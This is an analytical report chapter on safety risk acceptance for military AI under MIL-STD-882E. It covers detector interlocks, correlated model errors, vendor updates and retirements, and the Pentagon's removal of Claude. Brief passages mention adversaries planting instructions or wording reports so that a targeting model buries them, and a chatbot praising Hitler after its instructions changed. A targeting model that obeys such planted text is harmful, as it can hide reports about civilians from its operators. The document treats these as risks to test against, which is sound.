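An interlock is an independent mechanism that stops a software error from becoming a mishap. Table B-I in MIL-STD-882E gives example criteria for grading a software defect by how many interlocks or human actions remain to prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap. A defect is High if no independent, functioning interlock remains, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain.

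A neural network that misses a person may have no defect in the ordinary sense, such as a faulty line of code. It makes sense to treat the miss itself as the defect and count from there:

| Design | What remains when the detector misses someone | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | Nothing | High |
| Separate ranging sensor that can cut the motor | One interlock | Serious |
| Ranging sensor, plus an emergency stop for a remote operator | One interlock and one human action | Medium |
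| Both, plus a bumper switch and a speed too low to kill | Two interlocks and one human action | Low |

These grades describe the software's contribution to risk, not the risk of the collision, so the last row can be Low even though the risk matrix never rates a lethal hazard below Medium. If the detector requires code analysis that nobody can complete, the program must record its contribution as High, even with interlocks in place.

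An interlock counts only if it is "functioning". A ranging sensor that stops the vehicle for every bush will annoy the crew, who may switch it off under pressure. The Army should therefore measure false stops as carefully as failures to detect people.

The safety analysis also has to cover whether each safeguard is independent of the detector. Suppose the remote operator watches the same camera feed the detector uses. At night, a soldier who appears too dark for the detector to find may also be invisible to the operator. If the operator looks only for the boxes the detector draws on the screen, the emergency stop adds almost no protection. An operator with a separate thermal camera would be a better safeguard, but one who watches four vehicles can't watch any of them all the time.

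The ranging sensor is more promising because it measures distance instead of recognizing people, so it can make the vehicle stop for a soldier in an unfamiliar uniform. However, its software may ignore anything close to the ground so that the vehicle doesn't stop for grass and ruts. Both the detector and the sensor could then miss a soldier asleep beside the track. In the design with both the sensor and the emergency stop, only the emergency stop would still protect that soldier, and only if the operator is looking.

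A program should count interlocks separately for each condition, such as dust, darkness or a person lying down, and use the lowest count to grade the design.

### Safeguards that fail together

Even a rare shared condition can invalidate a calculation that assumes independence. Suppose the detector misses one person in 100 and the ranging sensor misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters.

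Now suppose one encounter in 100 happens in thick dust. In dust, the detector misses half of the people and the sensor misses one in 20. In clear air, the detector misses about one in 200 and the sensor about one in 2,000. Their overall miss rates are still about one in 100 and one in 1,000, so testing each device on its own would give the same results as before. But they now miss the same person about once in 4,000 encounters, 25 times as often as before. Nearly all of these double misses happen in dust.

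The Army can check whether the ranging sensor tends to miss the same people as the detector by collecting several hundred cases in which the detector missed someone and measuring how often the sensor did too. If the detector misses one person in 100, collecting 300 cases would take about 30,000 ordinary passes, so testers should stage the conditions in which it does badly. If the sensor catches all 300, the Army can claim that the sensor misses no more than about 1 percent of the people the detector misses in those conditions. That is a weaker claim than one in 1,000, but it doesn't assume that the detector and sensor fail independently.

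The detector and the ranging sensor can also share a cause of failure outside perception. If both send their commands through one brake computer and it crashes, neither can brake the vehicle. A separate switch that cuts power to the motor avoids this, provided the vehicle stops quickly enough without power.

### A second model as a check

Buying a second model protects against the first model's mistakes only when the two fail in different cases. Recent research on language models suggests that different models often fail in the same cases.

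*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. It found that models often agree even when both are wrong. Agreement was higher when models shared a developer or an underlying architecture, or were of similar size. At the extreme, two Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related text-only model, gave the same answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong.

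More accurate models also had more closely correlated errors, which is a drawback for a buyer who wants two excellent models to check each other. Each will make fewer mistakes than a mediocre model, but those mistakes are more likely to be shared.

Buying from different companies doesn't fully solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a test of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. When models from both companies gave the same wrong answer, they also tended to be confident. The sample is small, and one of the comparisons is based on 12 shared errors and isn't statistically significant. Still, the results support the conclusion that agreement between two companies' models isn't proof that they are right.

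Some apparent agreement between models comes from the test format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) studied 24 models on multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. The pattern that remained after corrections was marginal, and Ali traced it partly to two pairs of nearly identical models. It is therefore uncertain how much unrelated models share errors, but copies and close relatives are clearly poor checks on each other.

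In Example B, two models might both neglect reports that come late in a long list. Adapting Ali's method, the staff could test for this by shuffling the reports and running the ranking again. If the families' report moves from 140th to 20th in the ranking, its position in the list was affecting the result, and the staff could combine rankings from several shuffles to reduce the effect.

The benefit of a second model depends heavily on how often both models fail in the same cases. Suppose each model leaves the crucial report out of its top thirty in 8 percent of cases. If their failures were independent, both would leave it out in only 0.64 percent of cases. If the second model failed in half of the cases where the first did, the rate would be 4 percent. The program would be wrong to use the 0.64 percent figure unless it had measured the overlap.

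These experiments tested language models on questions, so they don't show how often two vision models miss the same soldier. But the same concern applies, because if the Army fine-tunes two detectors from the same downloaded weights, both inherit any gaps in the vendor's photographs. A second detector built that way shouldn't count as an interlock in Table B-I until it has found most of the people the first one missed. A different kind of sensor is probably a better use of the money.

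### The officer as a safeguard

Table B-I doesn't clearly support the common claim that Example B is safe because an officer makes the final decision. A human action counts toward the Serious, Medium and Low grades, but the High grade mentions only interlocks. If an officer is the only safeguard, the defect fits both Serious, because one human action remains, and High, because no interlock remains. High is the safer reading because the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone where someone could die.

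Even a careful, well-trained officer cannot act on a report that the model ranks below the top thirty, so there is no independent safeguard against this mistake. The officer is a better safeguard when the model exaggerates a threat in a report near the top, because the officer can check the original text.

Automation can also make people less watchful. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) that people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag. This is very close to the hazard in Example B, although the task wasn't targeting. EASA warns that operators may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

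A reviewer's check could count as an independent human action in Example B if the reviewer had another source of information, enough time to use it and the authority to stop a recommendation. An analyst who reads every report without seeing the model's ranking would qualify. If the model ranks the crucial report too low to be noticed 8 percent of the time, and the analyst overlooks one in ten of those reports, the staff would miss it 0.8 percent of the time. The Air Force's rules for its Arnold test complex give human error rates as high as one in ten for safety-critical work, so the rate assumed for the analyst is cautious but plausible.

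Spot checks offer much less protection. If an analyst reads a random 27 of the 270 reports that the officers skip, the chance of finding the one about the families is 10 percent. Over several months, though, these checks would help the program estimate how often the model leaves important reports among those the officers skip.

The database search is the most practical protection for a busy staff, because it narrows the reading to the few reports about the proposed building. If the model buries a report, the search provides one independent safeguard, and the defect is rated Serious. The rating drops to Medium if a separate analyst also checks who is in the building, using sources other than those reports. The staff should test both safeguards on days with several hundred reports, when officers will be most tempted to skip them.

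## Updates, retirement and withdrawal of a purchased model

A test result applies to one configuration, meaning one combination of hardware, software and settings. If the targeting staff in Example B finds that its model buries a crucial report in 8 percent of cases, and the vendor then installs new weights, the staff knows only how the old model behaved.

MIL-STD-882E ties risk acceptance to a configuration in the same way. Under paragraph 4.3.7, the government must receive the configuration and supporting documents behind each formal acceptance and keep them for the life of the system. Under 4.3.8, the program office must watch for later changes and make sure the people who manage risk hear about them. The Department of Defense suggests including those people in configuration control, the process by which a program approves and records changes.

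In Example A, the Army can meet the first duty by storing the detector's weights, code and settings. In Example B, the government never receives the weights, so it can't store them. Even if a description of the configuration were enough to meet the duty, a version name provides very little detail, and nobody could run the model from it.

Not having a copy of the model would matter most after an accident. The standard requires program offices to help investigate the most serious mishaps by analyzing the hazards that contributed to them. If a strike kills a family in November and the vendor retires the model in January, investigators can't rerun it on the same reports to see whether it would again rank the same one too low. The staff should therefore log every input, ranking and version name, although the log would show only what the model did that day, not how often it would do the same thing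 again.

### What has to stay fixed

Two runs test the same item only if everything that shapes the output is the same in both:

| What must match | Example A, open weights | Example B, hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including any adapter and any rounding | The Army stores the file and its hash | The vendor holds them |
| Preparation of the input, such as resizing images or splitting text into tokens | The Army controls it | The vendor controls most of it |
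| Standing instructions | None | The staff writes some, and the vendor may add others |
| Settings, such as the confidence score for braking or the amount of reasoning | The Army controls them | The staff controls those the vendor offers |
| Filters, and the routing of requests between models | None, unless the Army adds them | The vendor controls its own |
| Software and chips that run the model | The Army controls them | The vendor controls them |

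The same configuration can give different answers to identical requests. Language models often choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers can vary even without that randomness, because servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes the arithmetic. Two reports that nearly tie for thirtieth place could therefore swap places when the same request is repeated. A fixed configuration should still give a stable failure rate, so the staff can combine results from two test runs only if both used the same configuration.

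Sometimes a program can't hold a setting constant. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and requests that include it now fail.

### How much hosted models change

A vendor can alter a product's behavior without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's programming tools in spring 2026 to three such changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four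 days. Customers who queried the models directly were unaffected.

The same instruction could be dangerous in Example B, because a shorter summary is more likely to leave out the families. The staff would see the usual model name and might welcome the shorter summary.

Outside researchers have tried to measure how often such changes happen. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses where customers query hosted models) every hour for more than four months. They sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of possible next tokens. They flagged a change when the average probabilities moved far outside their normal range.

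The team flagged 37 changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models hosted by other companies. A program that picks an open model but pays someone else to run it can therefore lose the stability that made the model attractive. The team found one change at xAI and none at OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints it monitored for a combined 6.9 years. By the 3/*n* rule, the OpenAI result is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

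None of the 37 changes is confirmed. Two hosting companies declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and xAI didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new chips.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compared models' answers to a fixed set of prompts, using 800 short requests per check. In controlled tests with hourly checks, their monitor caught a different model, a new version, new serving software and rounded weights at the next check. A small change in temperature took 18 checks to detect. In November 2025, they also monitored the open model Kimi K2 as served by several companies. The developer's own endpoint was stable throughout, while another company's set off the alarm at nearly every check.

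The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent between the March and June 2023 versions, which shows that a new version can break a system built around the old one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites the drop as occurring "without any version change", but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original researchers openly compared different versions. The drop therefore doesn't show that a vendor secretly altered a fixed version.

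The staff in Example B could afford to run its own monitor. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with the one-letter method cost about 14 cents a year, but the method requires the vendor to return the probabilities, and many don't. An alarm would show only that something had changed, so the staff would have to repeat its own tests to learn whether the model now buries more reports.

### Pinning and retirement

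Vendors usually let customers pin a version, which means requesting one dated release instead of whichever is newest. Pinning protects a program from routine upgrades until the vendor retires that version, after which requests for it fail.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants. Preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Recent retirements show what this means in practice:

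| Model | Date of version | Notice given | Retirement | Length of notice | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
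| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |

OpenAI gives no reason in its list for GPT-4.1's shorter notice. The replacement it recommends can also change during the notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5, but by mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A program that had spent the autumn testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide whether to start again with GPT-6.1 Sol.

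These are public terms, and a military agreement may set others. Retirement dates can also depend on who hosts the model. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude, and Microsoft has warned its cloud customers that some models are retired without a deprecation period. A program that fine-tunes a hosted OpenAI model loses its fine-tuned version when OpenAI retires the base model.

Military equipment lasts much longer than any of these models. The Air Force still flies B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s. If the targeting system in Example B stayed in service for only 20 years, and each version of its model lasted 12 to 21 months, the staff would go through 11 to 20 versions, each of which would need its own tests.

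Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number served, which gives vendors a practical reason to retire them. A large customer may be able to pay to keep using a retired model, since OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

An open-weight model has no retirement date, but the Army still can't keep the whole system fixed for 20 years. The vehicle's computer will eventually wear out. If its replacement uses different chips and software, the stored weights will run in a new configuration, and the Army will have to check that the detector still finds the same people.

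### An update to Example B

Suppose the vendor announces that it will retire the model the staff uses. The staff should compare the old and new versions while it can still query both. It writes 500 new sets of reports, each with one crucial report about civilians, and runs them through both models.

The old model leaves the crucial report out of its top thirty in 40 sets (8 percent), and the new one does so in 30 (6 percent). Before treating this as an improvement, the staff should check which sets changed. The new model might, for example, fix 28 of the old failures and introduce 18 new ones. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five, so the staff couldn't yet claim that the new model is safer.

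The 18 new failures deserve the most attention. If 15 of them involve reports that mention the families only in the last paragraph, the new model has a weakness that the staff hasn't planned for and couldn't have seen from the overall rate.

The staff also has to repeat its tests with planted instructions, padded reports and shuffled lists. It should recheck how often the database search and the separate analyst catch the model's misses, because they may catch a smaller share of the new ones. It doesn't need to retest officers working without the model unless their workload or training has changed.

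Smaller changes call for less:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The vendor installs new weights | All tests of the model, and of how well the safeguards catch its misses |
| The vendor adds an instruction | Tests of omissions, summary length and padded reports |
| The vendor changes a filter | Tests with reports of killings, and the count of reports returned |
| The vendor changes its software or chips | A smaller sample of sets, then the full test if the results shift |
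| Officers read twenty reports instead of thirty | The omission rate at twenty, and the software control category |

MIL-STD-882E has two triggers for new risk acceptance. Under paragraph 4.3.8, an official must accept the risk again if the program discovers a new hazard or assigns a known hazard a higher risk level. But when officers read only thirty reports, the model's contribution to risk is already High, the top level, so a much worse model would not set off this trigger. Paragraph 4.3.7 is broader, because it calls for acceptance of a revised risk when experience after fielding shows that the risk is higher or lower than previously recognized.

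The staff can avoid the gap by writing its own triggers into the original acceptance, such as requiring a new signature for any new weights, any new kind of failure, or an omission rate whose 95 percent upper bound exceeds 10 percent. The new model's 30 misses in 500 give an upper bound of about 8 percent, which is within the limit. It would still need a new signature because its weights are new and its trouble with last paragraphs is a new kind of failure.

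A vendor's notice period may be too short to complete an update. If the staff needs four weeks to write and run the test sets, two to study the failures and six to get the risk accepted, the update takes twelve weeks. Six months' notice is enough and three months' is barely enough, but 60 days' is too short. If the vendor withdraws the old version before the staff finishes, the staff can switch to a model nobody has fully assessed, with an official accepting that risk, or go back to the unsorted list of reports. The list is safer only if enough people are available to read it.

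### The case against freezing a model

A program that keeps a tested version of a model also keeps that version's faults. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better in tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting restrictions and resisting planted instructions. A program that froze Sol to preserve its safety evidence would have kept a model that was easier to attack than Astra.

A frozen model also goes out of date. Soldiers get new uniforms, towns change hands, and an enemy learns which wording makes the model rank a report lower. If the serving software is frozen too, it gets no security fixes. A program can also freeze a flawed version. A customer who had frozen Anthropic's programming tool during those four days in April would have kept the instruction that the company then withdrew.

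The argument for freezing a model is that people can work around known faults. If the Army knows that a vehicle's detector misses soldiers who are lying down, it can keep the vehicle away from places where soldiers sleep. A new detector might find those soldiers but miss ones carrying stretchers, and nobody would know until a test or an accident revealed it.

The best policy is to control when the model changes. In Example A, the Army can keep the old detector while it tests a new one and switch when the evidence favors the new one. If it finds a dangerous fault in the old detector, it can lower the vehicle's speed until it switches. The staff in Example B has this choice only while the vendor offers both versions, so a longer overlap is one of the more valuable terms to ask for in a contract.

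### The loss of Claude

A program can also lose a model that the vendor is still willing to sell. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks. In March 2026, the department ordered the models removed from its systems.

The dispute concerned two restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" of the models. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to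 accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by September 2. The restrictions also cover contractors that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

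The department holds that the military must be able to use the models it buys for any lawful purpose. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, argued that the military's rules and policies can't be "in the hands of one private company". Anthropic regards the designation as punishment for refusing a demand. In a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling against it would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires.

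Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covers.

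Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

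It is less clear how hard it was to remove Claude. Toh and Mullins, who want the military to depend less on vendors, wrote in October that it was uncertain whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cited press reports from March that the military was struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. Reports from that early are good evidence that removal was difficult at the start, but not that Claude was still in use after the deadline.

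Part of the difficulty probably came from models built into other companies' products. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform, includes language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. When the department bans one of these models, Palantir has to replace it, and each staff that relied on it has to test the replacement.

Open weights would not fully protect a program from such an order. The Army could still run a downloaded model, but it would have to stop if the department banned the developer's products. It would be safer to keep a second supplier's model ready, tested on the same sets of reports. A staff that can't do this should at least practice with the unsorted list, because officers who have relied on a ranking for two years may struggle to read several hundred reports without one.

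## Whether program offices can responsibly accept the risk

In Example B, an official has to accept the risk that the targeting staff's model will make a report about civilians easy to miss, whichever model the staff uses. MIL-STD-882E leaves the choice of official to department policy, and its definition of acceptable risk includes no rule for when that official should refuse.

### Who may accept which risk

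The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering in defense programs, assigns the decision by risk level:

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the user representative concur? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | The program manager | No |
| Serious | An official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Yes |
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads buying for a military department or agency, or the defense acquisition executive, who does so for the whole department | Yes |

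The user representative is a command or agency that speaks for the people who will use the system. Its concurrence lets operators and maintainers block a risk they find unacceptable (NDIA, 2015). This works fairly well in Example A, where the same Army command could speak for both the vehicle's crew and the troops who walk on the track. In Example B, the user representative speaks for the targeting officers, who are nowhere near the building, and nobody has to concur on behalf of the families inside it.

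For fielding decisions, the standard also identifies the user representative as the command designated under the JCIDS requirements process. The department rescinded that process in August 2025, according to a reseller's summary, Carahsoft's *Transforming the Defense Acquisition System into the Warfighting Acquisition System* (2025). Programs can presumably keep using the same commands, but they should get the designation in writing.

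Who accepts the risk can depend on facts that the program manager reports. If the manager in Example B records that officers will read every report, the model's unfinished analysis counts as a Medium risk, which the manager can accept alone. If the manager records that they will read only thirty, the risk is High and goes to the component acquisition executive. Because the manager is also responsible for the schedule, he or she has a reason to be optimistic about how much the officers will read.

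The choice of matrix also affects who can accept a risk. At the Arnold test complex, local rules in the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* rename the standard's Serious risk as Medium, and a group or division head can approve it without consulting anyone outside the complex. That may suit a test center that knows its own equipment. If the Army got approval to use such a matrix for Example A, a fairly junior official could accept a Remote chance of killing a soldier.

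### How the reforms changed these offices

On November 7, 2025, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of defense buying, with "speed to capability" as its guiding principle (Lehrer, Sopcisak and colleagues, *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform*, 2025). The overhaul turns program executive officers into portfolio acquisition executives, who serve four-year terms and answer for the results of a whole portfolio. The Army named six that month (U.S. Army, *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*, 2025). The Air Force had them in all 17 of its portfolios by July 4, 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*).

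The 2020 instruction doesn't mention the new title, but its phrase "program executive officer-level" most naturally covers these executives, so they would accept Serious risks. Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* describes their authority to move money and trade away requirements, which lets them reduce a risk as well as accept it. In Example A, an executive could give up some of the vehicle's speed to make a collision less deadly. But the same executive wants the vehicle fielded on time and has authority over the engineers and testers who might find a reason to delay it.

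According to Carahsoft, portfolio executives can waive technical standards and certifications that aren't required by statute or for safety. This shouldn't let them skip a hazard analysis, but people could disagree about whether they can waive tests that serve both safety and performance, such as measuring a detector's miss rate in rain.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a second waiver power by setting up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). MIL-STD-882E is department policy and not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it.

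The rule on who accepts a risk may change. A draft of Hegseth's memo called for revising the department's acquisition policy within 150 days to move decisions to the services and portfolio executives whenever possible, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Defense Department Draft Memo Reveals Major Restructuring of Military Weapons Procurement*. A program should check the rule's latest text before assuming that a High risk still goes to the component acquisition executive.

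### What a valid signature proves

MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the right authority is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". By this definition, a risk becomes acceptable when the official accepts it. The risk matrix determines who must sign for each risk, but it doesn't put any risk beyond acceptance. An official who accepts a High risk with the user representative's concurrence has made a valid decision, even after reading only one page of the file. Whether the decision was responsible depends on what the official knew and what else the program could have done.

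Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that a society should settle how much risk it will tolerate before anyone judges whether a system is safe enough. They trace this idea to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought technologists should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and "AI safety" organizations have taken over that decision in military AI and used the idea of an arms race with China to justify lower safety thresholds. They also warn that the industry has redefined terms such as "safety case", so an official may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

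MIL-STD-882's thresholds determine only who must sign to accept a risk, so a program can follow the standard fully and still accept any level of risk. Some who want the military to preserve its established standards cite MIL-STD-882 as one that defines thresholds for acceptable risk, which overstates what it does.

A real threshold would change the decision in Example A. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people exposed. Suppose a soldier steps into the vehicle's path ten times a year, and the vehicle kills the soldier whenever the detector and the ranging sensor both miss. If their failures are independent, both miss once in 100,000 encounters, which puts the soldier's annual risk at Starr's limit. If dust makes both miss once in 4,000 encounters, the risk is 25 times the limit. The Army might choose a different limit for soldiers in a war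 zone, but once it had chosen one, an official couldn't make the dusty route acceptable just by signing for the risk if that risk exceeded the limit.

### The case against acceptance

The objections to accepting the risk of a purchased model can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. An official can responsibly accept a risk only if someone has characterized it, meaning worked out how bad the harm could be, how likely it is and in what conditions.
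2. Nobody can characterize the risk of a model without evidence about how its developer made it.
3. Vendors withhold that evidence.

Conclusion: Officials who accept the risk of these models do so uninformed.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The critics put more emphasis on security and on who sets the thresholds, but the second premise is close to what Khlaaf and colleagues argue about military use of commercial models.

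### Missing evidence as a recorded risk

Defenders of the standard can answer the first premise by arguing that the process already accounts for ignorance. Under Table VI, a program records unfinished analysis as a risk, and a more dangerous function requires a more senior official to accept that risk, so the official knows the analysis is incomplete.

This does protect against hiding gaps, but test results don't change the rating, so a detector that missed nobody in 3,000 staged passes is rated High, the same as one that missed 200 people. Sending the file to a more senior official doesn't add evidence either.

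The first premise is too strict, though, because people responsibly accept poorly understood risks when they limit who could be hurt. A test pilot makes a new aircraft's first flight over an empty range because nobody yet knows how it will behave. MIL-STD-882E allows for this by letting an official separately accept "event risk", the risk of one configuration during one event, such as a test. In Example A, the program could assume that the detector fails to detect anyone and run the vehicle inside a fenced area. The program would then know a lot about the danger to soldiers even though it knew very little about the detector.

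The official needs a limit on the harm. Estimating the model's own failure rate is only one way to get it.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues on a Pentagon team, also counts gaps in understanding, or "risks related to the understanding of risks," alongside the known risks. Its top-level claim is that a system will achieve its purpose "without introducing unacceptable risks" while it stays within its defined scope. The developer must support that claim with an explicit argument that others can check, and must repeat the assessment after major changes.

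The framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A system counts as assured once the relevant stakeholders are confident enough and have accepted the case, which is nearly as circular as the definition in MIL-STD-882E. However, the framework covers a wider group of stakeholders because it includes people who are "subjected to the system". The families in Example B would qualify, though the framework doesn't specify who would speak for them.

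### Testing in place of training records

Khlaaf and colleagues base their case on traceability, the practice of documenting everything that goes into a system during development and manufacturing. They call it a core requirement for military systems and argue that commercial models lack it. For example, workers who rate a model's answers during training could degrade the model, on purpose or by accident, and the military would have no record of who they were. They conclude that it "may be necessary to insulate military AI systems" from commercial models, and suggest studying whether the military can build its own models without commercial sources.

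This is a good argument about sabotage but a weaker one about ordinary mistakes. The paper acknowledges that a model built only for the military would still be inaccurate, and tests of the task itself can often replace training records when the concern is ordinary mistakes.

Training records can also miss the cause of a change in behavior. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler because the company had updated its standing instructions. Khlaaf concluded that companies and adversaries can steer these models, which gives them too much control over military systems. Khlaaf's account also implies that even complete training records would not have predicted the episode.

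Testing has limits even for mature equipment. Kane and Chaudhry recall that in 2003 Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot did one narrow job and had been tested for decades, but its assumptions didn't hold in that war, and its operators had no way to question the sensor data.

The second premise is therefore false for a limited use in which the program can stage the dangerous conditions and an independent safeguard would catch a planted fault. Example A is such a use if its designers are careful. The premise is much closer to the truth in Example B, because an enemy would gain much by hiding reports and the staff can only imitate a real war.

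### Evidence that vendors withhold

Vendors publish little that would help a safety engineer, but the government also has a say in what it gets. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, requires the government to end contracts with companies that limit what the department may do with their technology, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The government has thus shown that it will give up a capable supplier over permitted uses. It could insist just as firmly on failure rates and test records, and when it doesn't, the lack of evidence is partly its own choice.

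That makes uninformed acceptance of the risk harder to excuse. A small program can fairly say that no vendor would answer its questions, but the department as a whole has much less of an excuse.

More disclosure would also require more reviewers, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has too few. Its Responsible AI Office began to build better testing processes in spring 2026 and then lost staff. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent tester, roughly in half. That office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee in the fiscal 2026 defense act, but by August all three deadlines had passed and the department had set up none of them.

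### Operators who cannot be inspected either

Armies rely on officers' judgment even though nobody can inspect an officer's brain. By this reasoning, a program that insists on knowing how a model learned holds it to a standard no human could meet.

Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk. They argue that AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human error, so a system that replaces a person should still meet the thresholds for safety-critical technology. Kane and Chaudhry disagree, at least about testing, and want independent evaluators to compare models with human analysts on classified data. They cite a 2024 evaluation by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which the Maven targeting system identified objects with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the system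 today, but they show that an AI system can fall short of a human baseline.

The comparison is useful if the program makes it condition by condition. Suppose a human driver fails to notice one person in 500, and the detector misses half as many, one in 1,000. If all the detector's misses involve people in rain ponchos, who make up one encounter in 500, then it misses half of them, and a soldier in a poncho would be far safer with the driver.

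People's mistakes also vary from person to person, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights. If the Army installs the same detector in 200 vehicles, a rainy morning could expose the soldiers in all of them to the same fault. Separate officials might each accept what looks like a small risk without seeing how many other programs depend on the same model. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023) partly addresses this problem by requiring one center to keep a database of the High and Serious risks that senior officials have accepted. The database would be more useful if each entry included the model's name and version.

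### The cost of delay

Pentagon leaders want officials to accept more risk in exchange for speed. Michael Duffey, the undersecretary for acquisition, described a shift "from a culture of compliance to one of calculated risk-taking", according to Marine Corps Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025). The January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The presidential memorandum keeps that pace but also makes AI reliability one of its four pillars.

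One argument for fielding systems quickly is that delay also causes deaths. Supply drivers die in ambushes while engineers test a driverless vehicle that could replace them, and a targeting staff may overlook more reports about civilians without a model than with a flawed one. A safety process that counted only the deaths a new system might cause would be badly biased.

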